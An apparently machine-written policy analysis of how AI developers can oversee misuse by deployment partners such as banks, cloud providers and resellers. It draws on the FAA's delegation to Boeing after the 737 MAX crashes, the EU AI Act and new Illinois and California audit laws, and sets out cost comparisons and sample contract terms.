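Outside classified work, a public body can usually get evidence that a developer cannot. Anthropic can see a bank's records only if a contract gives it that right. A bank regulator can demand the records by law, question the staff and punish anyone who lies to it. A bank that finds Anthropic too strict can also switch its assistant to another company's model, whereas changing regulators is much harder.

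A regulator loses no sales when a partner refuses review, and it should count the losses of fraud victims at other banks, which a developer may ignore. Both differences make direct review more attractive to a public body than to a developer. The main difficulty with direct review is staffing. Governments compete for AI specialists with the companies they oversee, and a team of 20 could not read the flagged traffic of thousands of partners. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide.

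A public body also has to answer for its decisions. It generally has to give a company reasons and a chance to respond before punishing it. A judge found that the US government failed to do this with Anthropic. Because voters notice disasters that an agency failed to prevent but rarely notice useful products it delayed, officials may be more cautious than the public would want. Delegating oversight can also tempt officials because it gives them someone else to blame.

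Aviation has the longest record of a public body facing this choice. The US civil aviation regulator, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has let private individuals certify work on its behalf for most of a century.

### How manufacturers certify aircraft for the FAA

A *type certificate* approves an airliner's design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

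Boeing's employees do much of the work for both, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. But Boeing pays the unit's members, so the company is reviewing its own work under a legal duty to the regulator.

For a new design, the manufacturer writes certification plans, each explaining how the manufacturer will show that some part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and delegates the others to the manufacturer's ODA unit. A member of the unit examines the tests and calculations and, if they are good enough, declares on the FAA's behalf that the part complies. The FAA tends to delegate more as a project goes on. Late in the 737 MAX project, Boeing's unit was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans, according to the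 inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

The main argument for this system is the amount of work it delegates. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also know their aircraft better than a visiting inspector could, much as a bank's compliance staff know its customers.

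A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegation was effective and should continue. It pointed to the excellent safety record of American aviation. That record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it is weak evidence of how much delegation contributes. Delegation may also weaken the agency over time, because engineers who only read other people's findings get less practice at making their own.

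### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small corrections in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far each time.

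The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change. The engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The agency therefore had some of the facts but had assigned nobody to put them together.

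Boeing did not share other facts with the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

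The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under the rule for honest reporting, their position was worse than a cloud provider's, because a unit member who delayed the aircraft risked his career at Boeing and the FAA offered him nothing in compensation.

More direct review would not have solved every problem with the FAA's oversight of Boeing. About 40 people at the FAA oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500, but the committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. A public body can therefore fail to act on a problem even when its staff see it.

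### How Congress and the FAA responded

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It also approves each member of an ODA unit and gives members advisers at the agency. The law forbids manufacturers from interfering with the members' work and protects employees who report safety problems.

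These changes reduced the pressure on unit members but did not end it. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising its unit. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

A bank regulator could copy the disclosure rule by requiring the bank to report when its assistant gained the power to do something new without human approval, such as issuing refunds. The bank would also have to explain what would happen if the assistant did this by mistake. The report would have to reach everyone who had approved the earlier version.

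The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing, for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. For the MAX, the failure had been in a different job, the review of the design. MCAS was part of that design, so every correctly built aircraft had it, and an inspector comparing an aircraft with its design would have found nothing wrong.

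Direct inspection also failed to catch a serious production fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. By then, the FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate itself for more than four years. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft can't easily see bolts behind the cabin wall.

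In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production. In July 2026 the agency reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own. From 20 July it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its own inspections and audits. Airways, an aviation magazine, notes that this change does not put Boeing in charge of approving the aircraft's design.

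Alternating weeks between inspectors is a good way to test an intermediary, because both inspectors see aircraft from the same factory in the same months. But Boeing knew it was being tested, and it may become less careful now that the test is over. The test also could not reveal much about rare faults. If one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous defect, a sample of 300 would have a 55% chance of containing none, and the two inspectors would then look equally good however carefully they worked.

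Anthropic or a regulator could run the same test on AWS if customers agreed to let it read their traffic. AWS would judge the flagged cases one week and Anthropic the next, without customers knowing which company was reviewing. If Anthropic confirmed misuse in 9% of cases and AWS in 3%, AWS's reviewers would probably be missing some misuse.

### Who oversees whom under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides oversight by each company's role. A *provider* develops an AI model or system and offers it, or starts using it, under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. A deployment partner can be both. If a bank in Frankfurt builds a system on Claude to assess loan applicants, Anthropic is the provider of the model, and the bank is both provider and deployer of the loan system.

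The European Commission directly reviews providers of general-purpose models such as Claude through its AI Office. Since August 2025, these providers have had to give information to the companies that build on their models, among other duties. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover.

National authorities oversee most of the systems that companies build on these models. The national financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for financial institutions, law enforcement, border management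 and the courts, among others. The AI Office would therefore normally oversee Anthropic's Claude app, but not the Frankfurt bank's loan system.

The Act classes assessing whether someone can repay a loan as a *high-risk* use. Before anyone uses a high-risk system, it has to undergo an assessment against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including lending, the provider does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems, and many products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, have to go through a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has authorised to do such checks.

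A notified body must be independent of the provider, but the provider usually chooses and pays it, as factories chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old rules. National authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their authorisation.

Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under Article 26. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Wang notes that it may organise its staff as it likes for the human oversight the Act requires. If the bank has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. This duty to report is especially useful because it sends information from the partner to both parties that rely on it.

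None of these duties applies to the bank yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Existing banking rules still apply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would oversee companies and approve the assessors. A public body that plans to delegate therefore has to allow time to set up the intermediaries, because until they are ready it may have neither direct review nor delegated oversight.

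Other rules apply to partners sooner. Every provider and deployer must already support its staff in learning about AI, although the Digital Omnibus weakened this duty. From 2 December 2026, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, two new bans apply to systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these bans by leaving out reasonable safeguards, but a deployer breaks them only by deliberately using a system to make such material.

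The Act does much less to stop customers from using the bank's assistant to write scam emails. An assistant that answers account queries is not high-risk, so Article 26 would not apply to it even after the postponed dates. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while a voluntary code of practice for model providers requires extensive precautions. Responsibility for preventing misuse therefore falls mostly on the developer, who may be unable to see the traffic. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that AI agents make it less clear whether a national authority or the AI Office is in charge, which could delay a response.

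### What Illinois and California require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) regulates AI developers but not their partners. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules cover those whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A bank that uses Claude, or AWS when it hosts Claude, has no duties under these rules, though Amazon could have some if it trained a large enough model of its own.

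From 1 January 2028, a large developer has to publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. This is the risk that its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Act covers help with weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control, but not ordinary fraud by a bank's customers.

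The developer also has to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which have similar laws, require no such audit. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on site and forbid it to copy anything. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send that version to the state.

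These rules are stricter than the developers' current arrangements with embedded evaluators. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. The audit provisions do not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. The developer also writes much of the standard, because the auditor examines whether the developer has followed its own framework.

That framework could still affect partners. If Anthropic's framework required a person to review every serious cyber flag on Bedrock, an auditor could ask for evidence that AWS had done these reviews. Anthropic would then need a contract that let it get that evidence. The law firm Thompson Coburn expects the Act to influence business customers in a similar way, through restrictions in their AI contracts and the checks they make on suppliers.

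Civil penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the reseller Carahsoft. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them. If an audit had a 50% chance of revealing a violation, a $1 million penalty would deter a developer only if the violation saved it less than $500,000. Bad publicity from a critical report could easily cost the developer more.

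California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the people who check AI. The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. The law does not require any developer or deployer to hire one.

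The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the rules they must follow. An auditor may not check its own work, or take on a client if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee, was materially involved in the client's relevant work during the previous 12 months. Its report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not examine.

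A rule like this could have prevented Anthropic from choosing Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group, as an auditor. But the law covers only audits of compliance with state law, so it probably does not apply to voluntary evaluations of a developer's models.

| Rules | Bind the developer | Bind the deployment partner | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | Only if it becomes a model provider | August 2025 |
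| EU, high-risk systems | Only if it provides or uses the system | Yes, as provider, deployer or both | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, bans on abusive sexual images | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | No, only verifiers that apply | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | No, only auditors | No | 1 January 2029 |

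Of these laws, only the EU's places direct duties on a deployment partner for how it uses AI, and most of those duties do not apply yet. In the United States, the partner's duties come mainly from its contracts and its industry's regulators, such as the OCC for national banks. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a sign that other states, and possibly Congress, will require audits.

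### Licensed private overseers

Early drafts of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified product later hurt someone, the certificate would have given the developer a defence against a lawsuit. Legislators first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

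A later draft would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes two sets, one for meeting the law and another for going well beyond it. Amendments in August removed both the commission and the standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still considered the remaining framework premature.

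The early drafts resemble a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose a market in regulation, which would work as follows:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
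2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those results.
3. Every company in the regulated industry has to buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

If this worked as intended, private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. One might develop software that detected fraud with half as many false alarms, and win clients from a rival that relied on staff reading conversations. The government would need to understand the work of perhaps ten private regulators instead of a thousand banks. It could also pay for fewer specialists, since companies would pay the private regulators.

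But a company may prefer a regulator that asks fewer questions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found this problem in New York's vehicle emissions tests, where drivers chose among private garages licensed by the state. Garages that faced more local competition were more lenient. A driver whose car fails can go to another garage next year, and a bank could similarly switch regulators after a critical review.

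Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators answer to the government as well as to their clients. A lenient one may attract clients, but it loses its whole business if the government takes away its licence. Suppose that leniency brings a private regulator five more clients, each worth $400,000 a year in profit, and that its licence is worth $20 million. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is below 10% a year. The government also has to be willing to carry out the threat, which is difficult if there are only two private regulators and half the industry depends on each.

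The reply is strong where failures are frequent enough to measure. If private regulators oversee fraud controls, the government can compare fraud rates among their clients within a year or two, after adjusting for differences between the clients. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose each private regulator has 20 clients, and each client has a 0.1% chance of a disaster per year under a careful regulator and a 1% chance under a careless one. Over five years, the careless regulator has a 37% chance of seeing no disasters. The careful regulator has a 10% chance of seeing at least one disaster, and could lose its licence through bad luck.

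For rare disasters, the government would therefore have to examine the private regulators' work as well as their results. It could repeat a sample of their reviews, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could assign clients at random, which would stop regulators from competing on leniency but remove the reward for better methods. As a compromise, it could let companies choose a regulator but require the government's consent to leave one soon after a critical review. All of these measures need some specialists in government, so a regulatory market would reduce the shortage of expertise but not end it.

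No American state has put the whole proposal into law. Illinois requires developers to buy audits, but has no system for licensing the auditors. California will designate expert verifiers, but nobody has to hire them, and a strict verifier may find few customers. A state that combined Illinois's requirement with California's designation system would have most of a regulatory market for developers. That market wouldn't cover deployment partners unless the law also required them to hire an overseer.

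## Choosing a structure and writing the arrangement

Few laws yet require anyone to oversee a deployment partner, so the developer usually decides who will do it and writes the decision into a contract. The developer can work through five questions in order.

| Question | Answer | Structure it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst misuse, and can anyone undo it? | Mild or reversible | Self-review |
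| | Severe and permanent | Direct review |
| Who can lawfully see the data? | Only the partner | Self-review, with software that raises flags |
| | The partner and its cloud provider | Review by the cloud provider |
| | The developer too | Any |
| Does detection need comparison across customers? | No | Any |
| | Yes | Direct review, or a cloud provider with many customers |
| What does the overseer lose by reporting? | Little | Delegated oversight |
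| | More than it gains | Direct review, or delegation with frequent back-checks |
| Can the developer still suspend access? | Yes | Delegated oversight |
| | No | An overseer who can suspend it, or no deployment |

Severity comes first because it determines how much the other answers matter. If the bank's assistant wrongly waives a fee, the bank can charge it again, and its reviewers will learn what to look for after a few such mistakes. If a partner's agent publishes a working attack on hospital computers, nobody can withdraw it, and improving the review process afterwards will not help the hospitals.

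The law can rule out a structure that would otherwise work well, and finding out what it allows takes time. According to Help Net Security, eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks spent months settling with Anthropic who would hold the data and when a person could look at it. When misuse would be severe but the developer can't lawfully see a partner's data, the developer has to find reviewers who can, such as an outside firm with the right clearances, or withhold its most dangerous models from that partner.

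A reviewer can recognise one person asking for a scam email without seeing other customers' traffic, but needs that traffic to recognise an attack spread over 400 accounts. Most partners face both risks, so the partner can read the conversations while the developer or cloud provider compares the times and network addresses of flagged activity across customers.

An overseer has more to lose from reporting some people than others, so Anthropic could let the bank handle stolen keys and send complaints about the bank's own product team to someone else.

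A poor reviewer does less damage if the developer can still suspend access, because the developer can act on misuse it learns about some other way. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude it had given the Department of Defense, so it could not have stopped misuse there even if reviewers had caught all of it.

### Three partners

The five answers often conflict, and the expected-cost comparison can help decide which structure to use. The yearly total is again R + M × L, where R is the cost of review, M is the expected number of serious cases missed, and L is the loss per case, here including losses to victims. The numbers below are invented, and money is in thousands of dollars.

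| Partner | Reviewer | R | M | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Developer | 360 | 0.1 | 400 | 400 |
| | Cloud provider | 100 | 0.2 | 400 | **180** |
| | The bank | 30 | 0.4 | 400 | 190 |
| Reseller | Developer | 40 | 0.3 | 60 | **58** |
| | Cloud provider | 25 | 0.7 | 60 | 67 |
| | The reseller | 5 | 1.5 | 60 | 95 |
| Laboratory | Developer | 150 | 0.002 | 50,000 | **250** |
| | Cloud provider | 90 | 0.004 | 50,000 | 290 |
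| | The laboratory | 40 | 0.01 | 50,000 | 540 |

The bank runs its customer assistant on Fable 5.1 through AWS and also uses the model for confidential work on mergers. Direct review would cost $60,000 in staff time and delay, and it would lead the bank to move its merger work to another developer, which would cost Anthropic $300,000 in profit. If AWS did the review instead, it would cost $50,000, and the bank would move only a little of its merger work, which would cost Anthropic another $50,000 in profit.

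This lost business determines which option is cheapest. If the bank's lawyers concluded that Anthropic could read the merger documents after all, and the loss under direct review fell below $80,000, direct review would be cheapest. If they became stricter about AWS, and the loss under AWS rose from $50,000 to more than $60,000, self-review would be cheapest. No real estimate could be precise enough to show whether AWS or the bank's own staff would be cheaper here, so Anthropic could reasonably let the bank choose between them.

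The small reseller sells access to Claude through its own writing app. It has 3,000 users and knows only their email addresses. Some may be running scams, and nobody can tell how many. Direct review is the cheapest structure, but it costs $58,000, and the reseller brings in only $50,000 a year in profit. On these numbers, Anthropic should turn the reseller down, which it can do because its terms forbid resale without its approval.

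The decision depends on whether reviewers can tell the users apart. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude to consider requiring accounts, giving each user an ID, and warning or suspending repeat offenders. Suppose the reseller did this and passed the IDs to Anthropic as end-user identifiers. Reviewers could then treat all of one person's suspicious conversations as one case. If that reduced the cost of direct review to $25,000 and the missed cases to 0.2 a year, the total would be $37,000 and the reseller would be worth having. If fake IDs halved both improvements, the total would be $47,500 and the reseller would be barely worth having. Anthropic lets companies decide whether to pass on the IDs, but it should probably make this a condition of approval for resellers like this one.

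The third partner is a security laboratory that looks for flaws in hospital equipment, using a version of the model with fewer safeguards. A thief who got into its account could do enormous harm. Direct review is cheapest if one such break-in would cost more than $30 million, review by the cloud provider is cheapest between about $8 million and $30 million, and self-review is cheapest below $8 million.

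Nobody can estimate the loss that closely, and the developer will not learn from experience that its guess was wrong, because even the laboratory's own reviewers would miss only one case in 100 years. The developer should therefore start with direct review, which it can relax later, because it can't undo a disaster. It could also reduce the possible loss by letting the laboratory use the model only on a network with no outside connection.

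Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program serves partners somewhat like this laboratory. It lets approved security professionals use Opus and Sonnet models with fewer interruptions from Anthropic's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic, participants must allow data retention, but a customer whose data is otherwise not retained can set up a separate workspace, which limits the loss of privacy to the risky projects. Anthropic aims to decide on each application within two business days. That may be long enough to check who the applicant is, but probably not to check how well it protects its access keys.

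### Splitting the work with the partner

A mixed structure can combine the bank's knowledge of its customers with Anthropic's knowledge of attacks. In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), for example, Anthropic's software scans and the customer's staff judge what it flags. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the company confirms that a customer is eligible before the customer can take part, so Anthropic could keep out a customer it distrusts.

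Metz reports that the cloud provider runs the software in occasional 15-minute scans. An attacker could complete an attack between two scans, so the bank should ask how often they happen. It should also ask how far back each scan goes, which Anthropic had not disclosed in September, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also scans automatically, but OpenAI decides on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and, if it disagrees with a penalty, can show OpenAI the relevant conversations, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

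This gives innocent customers a reason to provide evidence. Suppose OpenAI restricts the bank after a severe cyber alert that came from the bank's own security test. The bank can show OpenAI the test and ask it to lift the restriction. A bank that was protecting a careless product team would probably not want to share its evidence. Under EFS, the bank has no such reason to provide evidence, because it can report a false alarm without showing anyone the conversation. OpenAI still can't treat a refusal to share the conversation as proof of guilt, because the conversation may contain privileged legal advice.

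Anthropic could improve self-review by adding an outside firm that the bank already trusts with confidential papers. The bank's staff would judge every flag, and each year the firm would re-examine the ten most serious cases and ten others chosen at random. If this adds $15,000 to the $30,000 cost of self-review and reduces missed cases from 0.4 to 0.25 a year, the total falls to $145,000, which is less than the total for either AWS or the bank's staff alone. The combined arrangement remains cheaper than AWS as long as it misses no more than about one case every three years.

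For the small reseller, the work could be split the other way. Anthropic would judge the flags, since it has seen far more scams, and the reseller would lock out the users responsible. Anthropic would then not have to suspend 3,000 people because of one.

### Terms for a delegated arrangement

The sample terms below are for AWS overseeing a bank on Anthropic's behalf. The periods and percentages are illustrative.

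| Term | What the contract could say |
|---|---|
| Scope | AWS scans every request to the listed models, including batch jobs and agent sessions, and names any traffic it does not scan. |
| Raw records | Anthropic can examine the conversations behind any case it has reason to doubt, on AWS's premises if the data cannot leave. AWS keeps records of its scan settings for three years. |
| Reporting deadlines | AWS reports an attack in progress within 24 hours and any other confirmed case within seven days. It sends a monthly count even if the count is zero. |
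| Back-checks | An outside firm re-examines a random 5% of the cases AWS cleared, and a sample of traffic that nobody flagged. |
| Payment | Anthropic pays the same fee whatever AWS finds, and makes up the margin AWS loses if its own report leads to a suspension. |
| Sub-partners | The bank gives another company access only after that company accepts the same duties in writing. |
| Past errors | Within five days of finding a fault in its scanning, AWS tells Anthropic which customers and dates it affected, and rescans the traffic it still holds. |
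| Suspension | Either company can suspend a user, a project or an account. The customer learns the reason and gets an answer to any appeal within two working days. |

The bank would have to agree to some of this too. AWS now tells customers that it does not share their content with Anthropic, so AWS could not let Anthropic or an outside firm read conversations without changing that promise.

Anthropic's standard contract with direct customers covers about half of the list. A customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its identity and use, promptly report a break-in to its account, and get Anthropic's written consent before transferring its duties to another company. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users has broken the usage policy.

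The contract does not set a deadline for reporting misuse by the customer's own users or give Anthropic a right to audit or back-check. If a bank with this contract discovered that its customers were writing scam emails, it would not have to tell Anthropic until Anthropic asked. A duty to report within seven days would be a small addition, and failing to report would then be a breach of contract.

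The same document limits what each side can recover from the other to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A start-up that has paid $5,000 could therefore owe Anthropic at most $5,000, however much harm it causes. But the limit does not apply if a third party sues Anthropic because the customer broke the usage policy. The customer then has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. So the customer is responsible for some of the harm to third parties, if the victims sue and the customer can pay.

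Public bodies that order Claude through the reseller Carahsoft get different terms. Federal agencies subject to a law against spending money that Congress has not approved do not have to cover such claims. A change to Anthropic's usage policy generally does not bind a customer during its current order unless the customer buys more or the law requires the change. If Anthropic banned a newly discovered kind of misuse, some customers could continue it until they renewed. Anthropic's terms for these orders also let it cut off a customer if Carahsoft has not paid, and do not require it to supply the customer directly if its agreement with Carahsoft ends. A public body that depends on Claude should negotiate a transition period.

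According to AWS's public pages, Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers may have zero data retention. The pages don't mention reports to Anthropic, reporting deadlines or back-checks, though the two companies' private contract may contain such terms. The bank therefore can't tell from these pages whether Anthropic would learn of a case that AWS had closed.

The scope also has to include any exceptions. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to bypass the company's safety measures or usage limits. A laboratory that tests those measures would need written permission stating which ones it may try to defeat and for how long, so that a reviewer can tell an approved test from a breach.

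Access to records matters most after something has gone wrong. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) points out that a company investigating an incident in someone else's AI system may depend on its contract for technical records and the supplier's cooperation. A bank that buys an agent from FIS has no contract with Anthropic for that agent unless it arranges one. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that for an important system, the bank could seek direct rights from the developer, including audit access. These rights would not replace FIS's responsibility. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them, in which case FIS could negotiate the same rights once for all its customers.

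A notice of a past error has to be specific enough for the recipient to act on. The commentary in SC Media recommends that a company testing AI models identify the affected tests and their dates, the control that failed, whether anything reached an outside network, and which evidence is still missing. AWS could give the same details about a scanning fault, with customer accounts in place of tests. A general assurance that scanning works would be useless, because everyone would already know that this assurance had been wrong.

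The payment term goes further than the Illinois and California bans on fees that depend on an audit's result, because it also compensates AWS for the margin it would lose by reporting.

Suspensions need an appeal process because automated systems make mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently because of a false positive. The company complained that it got no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form, according to Tom's Hardware. Suspending one account and providing a named person to call would have done much less damage. In a serious case, a developer can still act immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

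### Signs that the developer should take oversight back

An overseer that sends no reports may have nothing to report. Whether its silence is suspicious depends on how many reports similar partners produce. If banks of this size normally produce six confirmed cases a year, and cases arise independently, a bank with the same amount of misuse has only about a 0.25% chance of producing none. If they normally produce one, the chance is 37%. Anthropic should investigate in the first case, perhaps by sending test requests that the overseer ought to flag. It can learn almost nothing from a year without reports in the second case, or from one about the laboratory.

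Late reports often have an innocent cause, such as two reviewers leaving in the same month. Anthropic should track how long reports take as well as whether they meet the deadline. If reports that used to take two days now take six, they still meet a seven-day deadline, but AWS may have moved staff to other work. Anthropic could ask for more reviewers first and take over the urgent cases if nothing changes. For an attack in progress, it should take over after the first missed deadline.

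Some disagreement in back-checks is normal because honest reviewers judge borderline cases differently. If they disagree about 4% of cleared cases, Anthropic should expect two disagreements in a sample of 50, and would see six or more by chance less than 2% of the time. Anthropic should also check which customers benefited, because mistakes spread across small accounts suggest poor training, while mistakes that all favour AWS's largest customer suggest that AWS is protecting it.

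A change in the overseer's ownership or business can affect what it stands to lose by reporting problems, even while its reports still arrive on time. For example, AWS might win a contract to run all of the bank's computers, or an auditing firm might start a joint business with the company it audits. If the bank reviews itself, it might move its reviewers into the team that runs the assistant. The contract should require notice of such changes, and Anthropic should then ask the five questions again. The partner's own system can also change. Legal 500 recommends reassessing an approved system when a supplier substitutes a model or expands access to data, and keeping a record of each notice and decision. If a bank starts letting its assistant issue refunds, for example, the worst possible outcome changes, so the earlier answer about severity no longer holds.

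The developer needs to be able to take oversight back when it wants to. Anthropic could not immediately resume reading Fable traffic on Bedrock, because AWS no longer supports sharing content with developers and many customers have agreed only to review by AWS. Anthropic would need a new data connection and new permissions, which could take months. In the meantime, it could require AWS to refer every serious flag to an outside firm, or stop offering its most capable models on Bedrock.

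A contract can prepare for this by giving Anthropic the right to step in after specified failures and securing the customer's consent in advance. Anthropic would also need trained reviewers, and a developer that has delegated all oversight for two years may no longer have them. The two companies could rehearse a handover once a year using invented cases.

Anthropic should take back only the job that AWS is doing badly. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took over a different job, the final inspection of each aircraft, although the fault was in the design. If AWS scans all the traffic but clears too many flags, Anthropic needs to take over judging the flags but can leave the scanning to AWS. Once AWS has retrained its reviewers, the two companies could judge cases in alternate weeks. Anthropic could then return the work if their results matched and back-checks found few mistakes.
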